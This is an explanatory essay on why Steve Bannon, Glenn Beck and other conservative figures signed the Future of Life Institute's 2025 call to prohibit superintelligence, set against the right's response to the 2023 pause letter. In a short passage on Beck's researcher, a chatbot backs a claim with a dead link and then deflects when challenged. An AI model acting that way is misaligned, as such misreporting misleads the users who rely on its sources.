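# Why populist and national-conservative figures signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

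## What does the statement say, and who on the American right signed it?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a short statement asking for a ban on "superintelligence", hypothetical AI that would outdo people at nearly every mental task. Thousands signed within a day. Most of the famous signatories were scientists, business founders, former officials and entertainers, but they also included two stars of American conservative media, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist in the White House, and the talk radio host Glenn Beck. Their signatures drew attention because Trump's administration was trying to speed up AI development, and because few comparable figures on the right are known to have backed FLI's March 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in AI training.

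### The text and what it leaves open

In the 30-word statement, the signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to stay in force at least until most scientists agree that developers will build the technology safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met, so a safe design that the public rejected would stay prohibited.

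The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A program that proved theorems better than any mathematician would not qualify if people could still beat it at running a company or winning an argument.

FLI defined superintelligence less strictly elsewhere. Its press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), described it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". (FLI's website now dates the release 27 March 2026, but the text is from the October launch.) Journalists used the term even more loosely. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* treated it as another name for artificial general intelligence,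 or AGI, which usually means AI at about the human level. A law based on either of these definitions would apply earlier than one based on the preamble, which is the text people signed.

In the same preamble, FLI grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then lists concerns about superintelligence. The list starts with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, followed by losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then risks to national security, and finally human extinction. Someone who feared for wages or liberty but found extinction far-fetched could sign this text without much difficulty.

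The statement does not commit its signers to a bill, an agency or a treaty. It also leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus, how anyone would measure buy-in, and how a government would tell a forbidden project from a permitted one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, argued that the statement was only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

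Critics objected to the statement's vagueness. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI until August 2025, called it counterproductive and silly. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (pen name thezvi), himself a signer, recounts the exchange. Ball argued, roughly, that if countries fail to coordinate, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, whatever the signers want. If they do coordinate, they will need a global body with essentially unchecked power, which Ball thought worse. He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a flat "never", but he could not see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

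Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict. He has a point, since an inspector can find children on a factory floor, but there is no agreed test for identifying a superintelligence under development. Krishnan's label is harder to defend. The statement doesn't restrict existing AI products, and as thezvi noted, Krishnan himself doubts that even AGI will arrive soon. If it doesn't, a reasonable version of the ban would delay very little for years.

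The statement's loose wording probably made it easier for conservatives to sign. Bannon and Beck could back its demand without also backing a new federal regulator or an international authority.

### The organisers and the launch

Five people founded FLI in 2014, including Tegmark, a professor at MIT, and Anthony Aguirre, now its executive director. Dastin reported for Reuters, in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, that Elon Musk and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, another of the five founders, supported it early on. FLI's roots are in science and technology money, not conservative radio. Tegmark made a similar point on the day the statement launched, when he told the Associated Press that earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds".

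Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Bannon in its first sentence. It went online at 04:01 UTC on 22 October, one minute past midnight in New York, which suggests that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had briefed reporters under an embargo. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* put the first group of signers at more than 700. FLI then opened the statement to the public and by that evening was reporting more than 15,000 signatures. Its monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gave almost 65,000. By late July 2026 the counter stood at 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Nearly all the growth therefore came in the first weeks. The total does not show how many signers are conservatives.

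FLI chose which names visitors saw first. The front page opened with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell, followed by the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson. Bannon came sixth and Beck seventh, directly ahead of Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In the press release's subheading, Hardin called Bannon and Beck "leading media voices" and placed them higher, just behind Bengio and Hinton. In its newsletter, FLI jokingly asked who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on one letter.

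In *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, O'Brien (2025) of the Associated Press called the two conservatives, Bannon and Beck, a surprise and described their presence as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement. This is a reporter's account of why FLI would want them to sign, and it doesn't explain why they agreed.

### Four camps

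American conservatives who care about AI fall roughly into four camps, though many people belong to more than one. The populist right sets ordinary citizens against political, financial and technological elites, and Bannon is its best-known voice on AI. National conservatism is a related but more intellectual movement, whose writers and politicians have met at the NatCon conferences since 2019. They put nation, religion and family before free markets, so they are more willing than earlier conservatives to use the state against companies. The religious right consists of conservative Christians, mainly evangelical Protestants, who organised as a political force in the 1970s over questions such as abortion and schooling. The tech right, the newest camp, consists of technology investors and executives who allied themselves with Trump and want AI to develop fast under light regulation.

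In October 2025 the tech right had more influence in government than the populist right did. David Sacks, a venture investor, was Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. A week before the statement's launch he had accused the AI company Anthropic of fear-mongering, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. (Transformer disclosed that FLI donates to its publisher, though both men's views were public.) Dastin took Bannon's support as a possible sign of growing unease on the populist right at a time when people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts under Trump.

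### The signers

FLI's press release names five people on or near the American right as signers.

| Signer | Position | Closest camp |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Host of the daily programme *War Room*; former White House chief strategist | Populist right |
| Glenn Beck | Talk radio host | Small-government conservatism, with a populist manner |
| Johnnie Moore | President of the Congress of Christian Leaders; early supporter and adviser of Trump | Religious right |
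| Walter Kim | President of the National Association of Evangelicals at the launch | Evangelical, loosely tied to the religious right |
| Mark Beall | Former director of AI strategy and policy at the Defense Department | None of the four |

Only Bannon is indisputably a populist. He can also be called a national conservative, since his nationalism on trade and immigration is close to what NatCon speakers defend, though he works in mass media, not political theory.

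Beck is harder to place among populists and national conservatives than Bannon. He built his following as a champion of small government during the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and he campaigned against Trump in the 2016 Republican primaries. He later came to support Trump, and in 2025 Gizmodo described both him and Bannon as Trump allies. Beck shares the populists' suspicion of elites, but national conservatives want to use government power on markets, and he has spent most of his career warning against government power. Dastin named Bannon but not Beck when writing about the populist right, which seems correct. Beck's record also makes his signature the odder of the two, because a prohibition is one of the strongest uses of government power.

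Moore belongs to both the religious right and Trump's circle. Transformer named him as one of the most notable signers and as further evidence of strong concern about AI among religious conservatives. Some months earlier, he and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had sent Trump an open letter about AI, which Perrigo covered for *TIME* in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* counted about a dozen signers and described the letter as both optimistic and worried about AI. FLI hosts the letter on one of its websites, and Moore's comment on the October statement repeats a sentence from it almost word for word. The letter's signers asked Trump for leadership and offered him support, whereas the statement calls for a prohibition, so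 Rodriguez's signature on the letter is not evidence that he signed the statement.

Kim fits the populist label less well, and being an evangelical is not enough to make him a populist. His organisation, the National Association of Evangelicals, represents about forty denominations and has argued for refugee resettlement and a path to legal status for immigrants, positions that Bannon's audience would not share.

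Judging by his public roles, Beall does not belong to any camp. He came to the subject through defence policy and had already signed the one-sentence warning about extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published in May 2023. His 2025 signature therefore marks no change of mind and cannot help explain why conservatives who had stayed out of the earlier campaigns joined this one.

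FLI's newsletter mentions seven former members of Congress from both parties among the signers, so at least one more Republican, unnamed here, signed the statement. Joe Crowley, a Democrat, was among the first ten signers listed on the front page. Mike Mullen, the retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, served under both George W. Bush and Obama, but that was a military post and doesn't indicate his party.

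The tech right's best-known figures did not sign. Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*, listed Sacks and Musk among the notable absentees, though Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. Readers could also mistake both men for signatories, because FLI printed their remarks about AI on the statement's website, next to remarks by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI, who did not sign either. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers and had not expected them to join.

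On the day the statement was released, the Associated Press and Transformer called Bannon and Beck "conservative commentators", while Reuters, Gizmodo and Futurism called them "right-wing" media figures. None of these five outlets called any signer a national conservative. Turning Point USA, a right-wing activist organisation, published a neutral report that listed the technologists first and mentioned Bannon and Beck after Mullen and Rice. It repeated figures from a poll that FLI had released with the statement, and took no position on whether conservatives should sign.

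Moore, Kim and Beall each gave FLI a comment, and Hardin printed all three in the release. The release has no comment from Bannon or Beck, the two men named in its subheading. Neither responded immediately when Reuters asked for one, so launch-day readers weren't told why the two had signed.

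## How did the American right respond to the 2023 pause letter?

Few prominent conservatives are known to have signed FLI's March 2023 pause letter, but the right did not reject it. Several conservative outlets covered it, mostly without hostility. An analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank in Washington, called for government intervention. Johnnie Moore, who later signed the 2025 statement, argued publicly for a pause on the day the news broke.

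### The letter's demands

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), made headlines on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, its newest model at the time. The signers called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the important developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to "institute a moratorium". During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit how companies applied them.

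The signers also wanted lasting changes in law and government. They asked for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, official tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic. They also wanted a system for auditing and certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and well-funded institutions to handle the economic and political disruption they expected from AI, "especially to democracy".

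Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's staff defended the letter in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They stressed that the pause would bind only a handful of companies and leave existing products on the market. They suggested deciding which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4" by measuring the computation used to train them. In response to the worry about foreign rivals, they argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

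Several points in the letter could have appealed to populists. Its signers asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs and eventually replace humanity, and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. A footnote listed technologies that society had already restrained, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Religious conservatives had campaigned against cloning for years, and after the covid pandemic many on the populist right wanted gain-of-function research stopped.

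Other material was less likely to appeal to American conservatives. In the FAQs, FLI's staff listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage among AI's present harms, cited their support for the European Union's AI Act, and welcomed help from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. By 2023 many conservatives saw talk of "misinformation" as a pretext for censorship, and they had little liking for the EU or the UN.

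### Names on the list

The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. On launch day, Kahn (2023) reported on the first signatories for Fortune in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, describing the prominent ones as technologists and AI researchers. A blog post, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), reproduces roughly the first 1,340 names. This copy is unofficial and covers less than 5 percent of the total, so a person's absence from it does not prove that they never signed.

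Most of the signatories in the copy are professors, engineers and company founders. Bannon, Beck, Moore, Kim and Beall do not appear in it, and nobody in it lists a Republican office as their affiliation. The best-known American politicians in it are Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and later co-founded the centrist Forward Party, and Timothy Wirth, a retired Democratic senator.

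Emily Jashinsky is the clearest exception to the claim that conservatives stayed away. She appears at number 1,082 as host of *Federalist Radio Hour*, the podcast of the conservative magazine The Federalist, and of the political show *Counter Points*. Her entry should be treated with some caution because FLI admitted that pranksters had added false names before the official launch and vouched only for the names at the top of the list. Matthew Lowenstein, a research fellow at the right-leaning Hoover Institution, is a weaker example because working there does not establish his politics. One retired executive gave "Libertarian / Objectivist" as an affiliation. These are few examples from 1,340 names, though a better-known conservative could be among the other thirty thousand.

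Elon Musk, third on the list and the pause letter's most famous signer, may be the largest exception, if he counts as a man of the right in 2023. He had urged Americans to vote Republican in the 2022 midterm elections. After buying Twitter, he had also given journalists the "Twitter Files", internal documents about its moderation of posts, and this made him a hero to many conservatives. But he had not yet allied himself with Trump, and he later belonged to the tech right rather than to Bannon's populists.

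Moore publicly supported the pause, though there is no evidence that he signed the letter. He told Faithwire, a Christian news site, "I think we ought to pause," and said he was joining his voice with Musk's and those of the scientists (Hallowell 2023, *‘Doomsday Clock’ Ticks*). He feared a race towards autonomous weapons, theft of the technology by North Korea, and mass unemployment. Unlike most opponents of the pause, he also thought that the United States was far enough ahead to delay.

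On Twitter that day, Moore called AI a blessing and proposed an American summit that would include religious leaders and people "from between the coasts". He was not asking for AI research to end. Similarly, in the evangelical letter to Trump that Perrigo covered in 2025, Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wanted fast progress on useful tools, but no autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. Moore's signature on the 2025 statement therefore fits a position he had held for more than two years. Beall had not changed his mind either, so any change of behaviour that needs explaining is mainly Bannon's and Beck's.

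### Musk and "woke AI" in conservative coverage

Conservative outlets mostly presented the letter as Musk's. The Daily Wire, the news and opinion site co-founded by the commentator Ben Shapiro, put him first in the headline *Musk, Wozniak, Other Tech Leaders Call For Six-Month Pause On AI Development*. It also referred to "Musk's Call" in the headline of a second article, *‘The Sky Is Not Falling’ Versus ‘Everyone On Earth Will Die’*.

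That second article reported a dispute between technology experts. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with industry funding, called the letter's claims "outrageous and unfounded" and warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, thought the signers had badly understated the danger. The Daily Wire did not quote a conservative politician or commentator on either side, so its readers got no guidance on what a conservative should think of the letter.

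TheBlaze, the outlet that Beck founded, was just as neutral. Its article *Elon Musk, tech experts urge AI labs to pump the brakes* reported that Musk's foundation was FLI's main funder, citing the European Union's transparency register. It listed the proposed regulators, watermarks and liability rules without objection. It ended with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that he was "a little bit scared" of his company's creation and that it would probably eliminate many jobs. The article doesn't quote Beck, and a staff writer's news report is poor evidence of what he thought.

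On *Fox & Friends*, the British conservative author Douglas Murray called the request for a moratorium extraordinary and took it as a sign that experts were worried, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*.

In a longer article that week, Fox News connected the letter to Musk's campaign against "woke" AI, which its audience already knew about. In December 2022 Musk had tweeted that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. In February he had called it a serious concern that ChatGPT would write an admiring poem about Joe Biden but not about Trump. Fox suggested that this campaign had influenced his support for a pause. It noted that the letter's phrase about "propaganda and untruth" matched his complaints, but conceded that it did not know who had wanted those words.

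The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) account of the drafting counts against a link between that phrase and Musk. FLI says its staff wrote the text after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits, and that everyone else learned of the letter only when asked to sign. Musk was a major donor, so FLI had a reason to play down his influence, but no evidence contradicts its account. Musk may well have signed partly because of political bias in chatbots, but that was not the letter's purpose, since the staff who wrote it never mentioned bias against conservatives.

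Fox also interviewed Jake Denton, a research associate at Heritage, who was less interested in future superintelligence than in ChatGPT. He expected it to replace the search engine, leaving people with answers curated by an AI company. "I think regulation is absolutely what's needed," he told Fox, and he objected to "unelected elites in Silicon Valley" deciding the future, which closely matched the letter's wording. Fox inferred that groups such as Heritage seemed inclined to support a government-enforced pause, although Heritage does not usually favor government solutions. Denton's remarks do not commit Heritage to a policy, but they show that a conservative could reach the letter's conclusion from a fear of censorship.

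AllSides' *Tech Experts, Including Elon Musk, Call for Pause on AI Development* compared coverage of the letter by outlets of different political leanings and found it generally similar, with Musk's name in almost every headline. Audiences differed in how they felt about him. In WNYC's *Tech Leaders Say It's Time to Hit 'Pause' on AI*, a host on New York's public radio station guessed that listeners had rolled their eyes at Musk's name. The first few people he had told about the story suspected that big companies wanted to stop everyone else from building new products. Moore, by contrast, took Musk's involvement as a reason to pay attention.

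Asked about the campaign in June 2023, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to a pause, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* had also found that few people at the launch expected a voluntary or government-imposed slowdown.

It is unclear what Bannon and Beck told their audiences about the letter that spring. Both were on air for hours every weekday, so they may have discussed it even if no remark of theirs is well known.

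### The two texts compared

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame, and says the 2025 statement has a broader coalition. The coalition is probably broader partly because the 2025 statement's policy is less specific.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Almost 600 words, plus notes | 30 words, plus a short preamble |
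| Addressee | AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories fail to act | Nobody named |
| Remedy | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| New agencies and rules | AI regulators, audits, liability, watermarking, public funding | None specified |
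| Public consent | Not a condition | Required before anyone lifts the ban |

The 2025 signers called for a harsher remedy, a prohibition with no end date instead of a six-month pause, but for a more distant technology. In 2023 the signers wanted OpenAI and its rivals to stop work immediately on the successors to a product that millions of people could already use. The 2025 ban was on something that did not yet exist, so a supporter could keep using ChatGPT, and even welcome the next version, without contradiction.

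The two texts also give power to different people. The 2023 signers wanted to move decisions from technology executives mostly to independent experts, auditors and regulators, and did not ask for public approval. The 2025 statement still requires scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe, but it also gives the public a veto. In FLI's launch release, Hardin objected that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". Requiring that consent is a natural demand for a populist, who thinks that elites settle too many questions without asking ordinary people, though neither Bannon nor Beck gave it as a reason at the launch.

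A smaller difference is in vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute's preamble to the 2025 statement mentions freedom, civil liberties, dignity and national security. The body of the pause letter uses none of these words and refers instead to democracy, jobs, propaganda and control. The newer list is closer to how conservatives usually talk about government and technology, though they also care about jobs and propaganda.

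### Why so few conservatives signed in 2023

Distrust of Musk explains very little about how the right as a whole responded to the letter. Conservative outlets focused on him and treated him respectfully, Denton praised his experience with the Twitter Files, and Moore invoked him by name. Bannon may have been an exception, but his 2025 quarrel with Musk does not show why he did not sign in 2023.

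Dislike of the other signers is not a much more convincing explanation. Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were near the top of both lists, and in 2025 Bannon and Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who served in the Obama White House. Bannon may have objected to some of the 2023 signers because he opposes transhumanism, the aim of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The early names in 2023 include officers of two groups associated with that movement, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (number 586) and Humanity+ (number 732), but they are so far down the list that he could easily have missed them.

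Some people on the right were already worried about AI by the spring of 2023. Moore was calling for a pause in March, Denton wanted regulation, in May Beall signed a warning about extinction, and Bannon and Beck had both warned their audiences about AI before the letter appeared. But conservatives could worry about AI without thinking that more powerful systems were the main problem, which may help explain their response to the letter. The Fox article's immediate concern was a biased chatbot already in use, which a six-month halt to training larger models would not have affected. There is no comparable evidence from 2023 on whether Kim was worried.

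It is harder to tell whether dislike of the remedy played a part. Some conservatives later accepted an open-ended prohibition, so they probably did not find a six-month pause too drastic. They are more likely to have objected to the proposed regulators. In 2023 a new federal AI agency would have been set up under the Biden administration, which many conservatives accused of pressing social media companies to censor them. Beck's small-government views gave him particular reason to object. But this is an inference from their politics, and nobody has produced a statement in which Bannon or Beck rejected the letter on these grounds. Denton, the one Heritage analyst on record, wanted the government to step in. The published objections came mainly from the technology world. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for instance, wrote on Twitter that having governments pause technologies they did not understand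 was "awful innovation policy", as Axios reported.

The most likely explanation is that FLI did not ask them. The institute drafted the letter with AI experts and the heads of AI-focused groups, then asked others to sign. Two days after the launch, its staff described a response that included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, but did not mention broadcasters or clergy. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, complained to Axios that the signers had already worked on the issue for a decade. Moore similarly complained to Hallowell that Silicon Valley had a blind spot about faith. By 2025, FLI was seeking conservative support.

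Still, no public evidence shows whom FLI invited in 2023. Bannon and Beck could have signed without an invitation, since anyone could add a name on the website, and the early list includes an electrician, a staff nurse and several schoolteachers. But famous people seldom join a petition unless somebody approaches them. FLI may also have approached one or both of them and received no answer. If so, their objections to the regulators proposed in the letter would matter much more.

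## What reasons did Bannon and Beck give?

Beck explained his signature on the radio within hours of the launch, telling listeners that losing control of technology would mean the end of humanity. Bannon does not seem to have given a comparable explanation. He attacked the AI companies often, before and after October 2025, and those attacks suggest several possible motives for signing. Neither man had answered Reuters when Dastin reported the launch, so the evidence comes mostly from their own programmes and from interviews.

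### Beck's warnings before he signed

Beck was worried about AI before the statement, though the record is patchy. In a 2025 article on his interview with Tegmark, Blaze Media staff wrote that he had "been warning for years" about an AI takeover, but they gave no dates and had an interest in making the company's star look far-sighted. *Dark Future*, his July 2023 book with Justin Haskins, is firmer evidence. In it he counted AI among the technologies he expected political and corporate elites to use against individual freedom.

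By the early summer of 2025, Glenn Beck was alarmed about AI but undecided about what to do. Congress was then debating a ten-year block on state AI laws, and Beck discussed it on air in *Is AI now UNCONTROLLABLE?* with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who campaigns for limits on AI. The two had met in about 2017, when Harris's subject was social media. Beck called himself "an optimistic catastrophist", someone who looks at a new invention, thinks it is great, and then thinks it could kill everyone.

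Beck was torn over policy. He said China must not reach advanced AI first, but that "we also have to slow down some". He wanted the states to try out different laws but recognized that fifty sets of rules might hold American companies back, and he asked Harris to help him choose. He trusted neither the Chinese government nor America's military-industrial complex. He also doubted that Congress could keep up, joking that its members were all about 8,000 years old. Harris suggested making AI companies liable for harm, protecting whistleblowers, and banning chatbot companions that try to keep children hooked. Beck asked his staff to put the proposals on his website so that listeners would know what to ask of their congressmen.

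He also distrusted ordinary chatbots. Jason, one of his chief researchers, described on air a chatbot that had supported a startling claim with a dead link. When Jason challenged it, the chatbot replied that it had attached the link to a story in circulation.

Beck's tone became more urgent in July. On the 9th, Musk's company xAI unveiled Grok 4, an AI assistant that Musk called "terrifying". Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025) reported Beck's reaction three days later. He described three stages of AI: narrow AI, built for particular tasks; artificial general intelligence; and superintelligence. He thought the world was still in the first stage, but that Grok 4 had brought the second closer than ever and that the step from there to superintelligence "could be overnight". If he was right, a government that waited for human-level AI before acting would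 have almost no time left.

He called 2025 "the last year that we have before things get really weird" and compared Grok 4 to an alien life form. He said the system scored 100 percent on any test in any field, but the same article reports that it scored 16.2 percent on ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to show how close a system is to general intelligence. His prediction still helps explain why he backed a ban on something that did not yet exist, since he expected the decisive step within about a year.

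### Beck's interview with Tegmark

The fullest account either man has given of why he signed is in Glenn Beck's *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, a radio interview with Tegmark that Beck broadcast on launch day. FLI's press release had already named Beck as a signer, so Tegmark cannot have persuaded him on air. They may have talked earlier, since Beck referred to a past conversation about whether anyone could stop superintelligence.

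Beck began his interview with Tegmark by reading the statement aloud and asking him to confirm that it was the full text. Before the interview ended, he read it again and told listeners, "That's all you're signing." He evidently thought its brevity would reassure them. This supports the idea that the loose wording made it easier for conservatives to sign, at least in his case.

Beck then read out some of the other names and found one, Yuval Noah Harari, "mind-boggling". Harari is an Israeli historian whose talks at the World Economic Forum have made him a villain to many American populists. Beck asked what such people could have in common, and Tegmark answered that they all had to choose between a future in which machines work for people and one that is all about the machines.

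Beck gave his own answer a little later. He said he disagreed with some of the signers "on almost everything", while others were his friends, and that the list was so varied because of what was at stake: "This is the end of humanity, if we lose control of our technology." He said technology would then become "a master and not a tool". Fear of losing control is the clearest reason he gave at the time of signing. It isn't specifically conservative, and Bengio or Russell could have said much the same.

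At the end of the programme, he again contrasted AI as a tool with AI as a master. He said people had nothing to fear from AI if they remembered that it was a tool and that they were in charge, but he expected too many users to let their minds weaken and leave their decisions to AI. If AI then reached general intelligence or superintelligence, he said, they would be its slaves, and "it has to stop."

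This mixes two separate dangers. People can become dependent on the chatbots they already have, and a ban on superintelligence would not prevent that. Beck also objected to general intelligence, although the text he had just read out covers only superintelligence. He mentioned that AI would change or eliminate millions of jobs, but as a subject for future programmes, not as a reason for signing.

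The distinction between AI as a tool and AI as a master also left Beck free to use the technology. In a later Christmas broadcast, he told listeners that he had spent the weekend working on something from "Glenn AI" and that they could get its first offering the next day.

Tegmark raised the complaint that nobody had asked the public. He quoted from *The Merge*, a 2017 essay in which Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote about people designing their own descendants and merging with machines, and asked who had consulted the average listener about it. "Nobody," said Beck. When Tegmark objected to a few men in San Francisco deciding for everybody else, Beck added, "For all of humanity." Later Tegmark cited FLI's poll, in which fewer than 5 percent of Americans wanted a race to superintelligence, and complained that companies were forcing it on people anyway. Beck agreed. He clearly shared the grievance,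 but Tegmark introduced it each time, so Beck's agreement is weaker evidence of why he signed than his remarks about control.

Beck brought his own suspicion of Silicon Valley to the conversation. Before Tegmark mentioned Altman, Beck said that Altman believed he was creating God and that many people in the industry wanted to meet the God they had made. Beck found this terrifying.

Beck also kept asking how anyone could stop superintelligence when China was racing to build it too, and he accepted Tegmark's answer that Beijing would not want a system it could not control. Tegmark then argued for regulation. He said the government already requires drug companies to prove that their products are safe and inspects restaurants before they can sell a sandwich, so exempting AI companies would be "corporate welfare". That phrase gave a small-government conservative a way to see the absence of rules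 as a favour from the state. Beck had spent years attacking federal regulators, but he did not object and said "Right" several times. Hosts often say that just to keep a guest talking, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his view of government.

Beck urged his listeners to sign, spelled out the web address, and asked them to pass it on. Tegmark said the purpose was to show worried people that they were not crazy or alone, because many kept quiet for fear of sounding like Luddites.

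### Bannon and *War Room* before he signed

By 2023, Bannon was giving the subject regular airtime through Joe Allen, *War Room*'s transhumanism editor. Allen is a writer who toured as a rigger for rock concerts and holds a master's degree from Boston University, where he studied religion, cognitive science and human evolution. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, the programme's coverage of transhumanism included an episode on the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

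Later that year Allen published *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, with a foreword by Bannon. In August Allen discussed the subject on Federalist Radio Hour's *Joe Allen On The 'Dark Aeon' Of Transhumanism* (2023). His interviewer was Emily Jashinsky, one of the few conservative journalists who appear to have signed the pause letter.

Allen's brief affected how *War Room* presented AI. Many AI researchers worry that people could accidentally lose control of a system meant to help them. A critic of transhumanism thinks the builders have bad intentions, because they want to replace human beings or turn them into something else, and AI is one of several ways to do that.

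Bannon made this accusation himself in June 2025. In a broadcast that Salon reported, he called the industry's leaders the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", naming Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He expected AI to bring the most radical transformation in human history, and said the most irresponsible people were in charge of it. He said they wanted money, power and eternal life, the last because they did not believe in the principles of the Judeo-Christian West. "It must be stopped," he said.

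Allen told Salon that the horsemen were a figure of speech. He thought Bannon was being much more literal when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, and more literal than Allen himself would be. Allen was inferring what Bannon meant, but he had worked with him on this subject.

Salon also suggested that Bannon's stance on AI might be part of his fight with Musk for influence on the right. Bannon had recently urged Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The rivalry probably sharpened Bannon's language, but it cannot have created his interest in AI, because he was already employing Allen before Musk allied himself with Trump in 2024, and he attacked Altman and Amodei as well.

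In May 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had also been warning Trump's supporters for more than a year that AI could devastate jobs. By that account, he began in the spring of 2025 or earlier, at least five months before he signed.

### Bannon after he signed

On 6 November 2025, two weeks after the launch, Bannon mocked technology executives on *War Room*. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, published the clip as *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025). He ridiculed the idea of these men as "a new aristocracy for MAGA", said they had never accomplished anything, and called them incompetent outside a very narrow area of technology. He was also uneasy that the country had bet its economy on them, saying, "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything."

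In June he had argued that the horsemen were dangerous because of what they wanted, but his charge against the boy geniuses was that they were fools with too much power. Someone could support a ban for either reason.

The same day in November, Bannon's network posted his complaint that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves more regulation than all of artificial intelligence (RealAmericasVoice, 2025, *BANNON ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*). Harris, a campaigner for AI rules, had already made nearly the same comparison on Beck's programme that summer, quoting an article about the proposed block on state laws.

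Bannon spoke at greater length a few days after AmFest, Turning Point USA's December 2025 conference, in an interview with Jon Stokes for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. Stokes is a technology writer who builds AI products and doesn't believe in superintelligence. Bannon had just attacked the commentator Ben Shapiro from the conference stage, in a dispute over Israel that was dividing the right. He told Stokes that the dispute was noise, on the level of a high school cafeteria, and that AI was "the central issue of our time". He expected AI to dominate the 2026 midterm elections.

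For Bannon, the basic question was political: "Who controls the country? Who decides what direction we go?" He thought either the "tech bros" or the American people would run things. He also used religious language, saying that "we are summoning the demon". Musk, one of the men Bannon called horsemen, had used the same image in a 2014 interview.

His most practical argument was that pursuing superhuman AI, unlike some other decisions, could not be undone: "Once you're down this path, it can't be reversed." Of all his published remarks, this comes closest to a case for the statement, because prohibiting an irreversible mistake is only useful beforehand. But he said it two months after signing and did not present it as his reason for signing.

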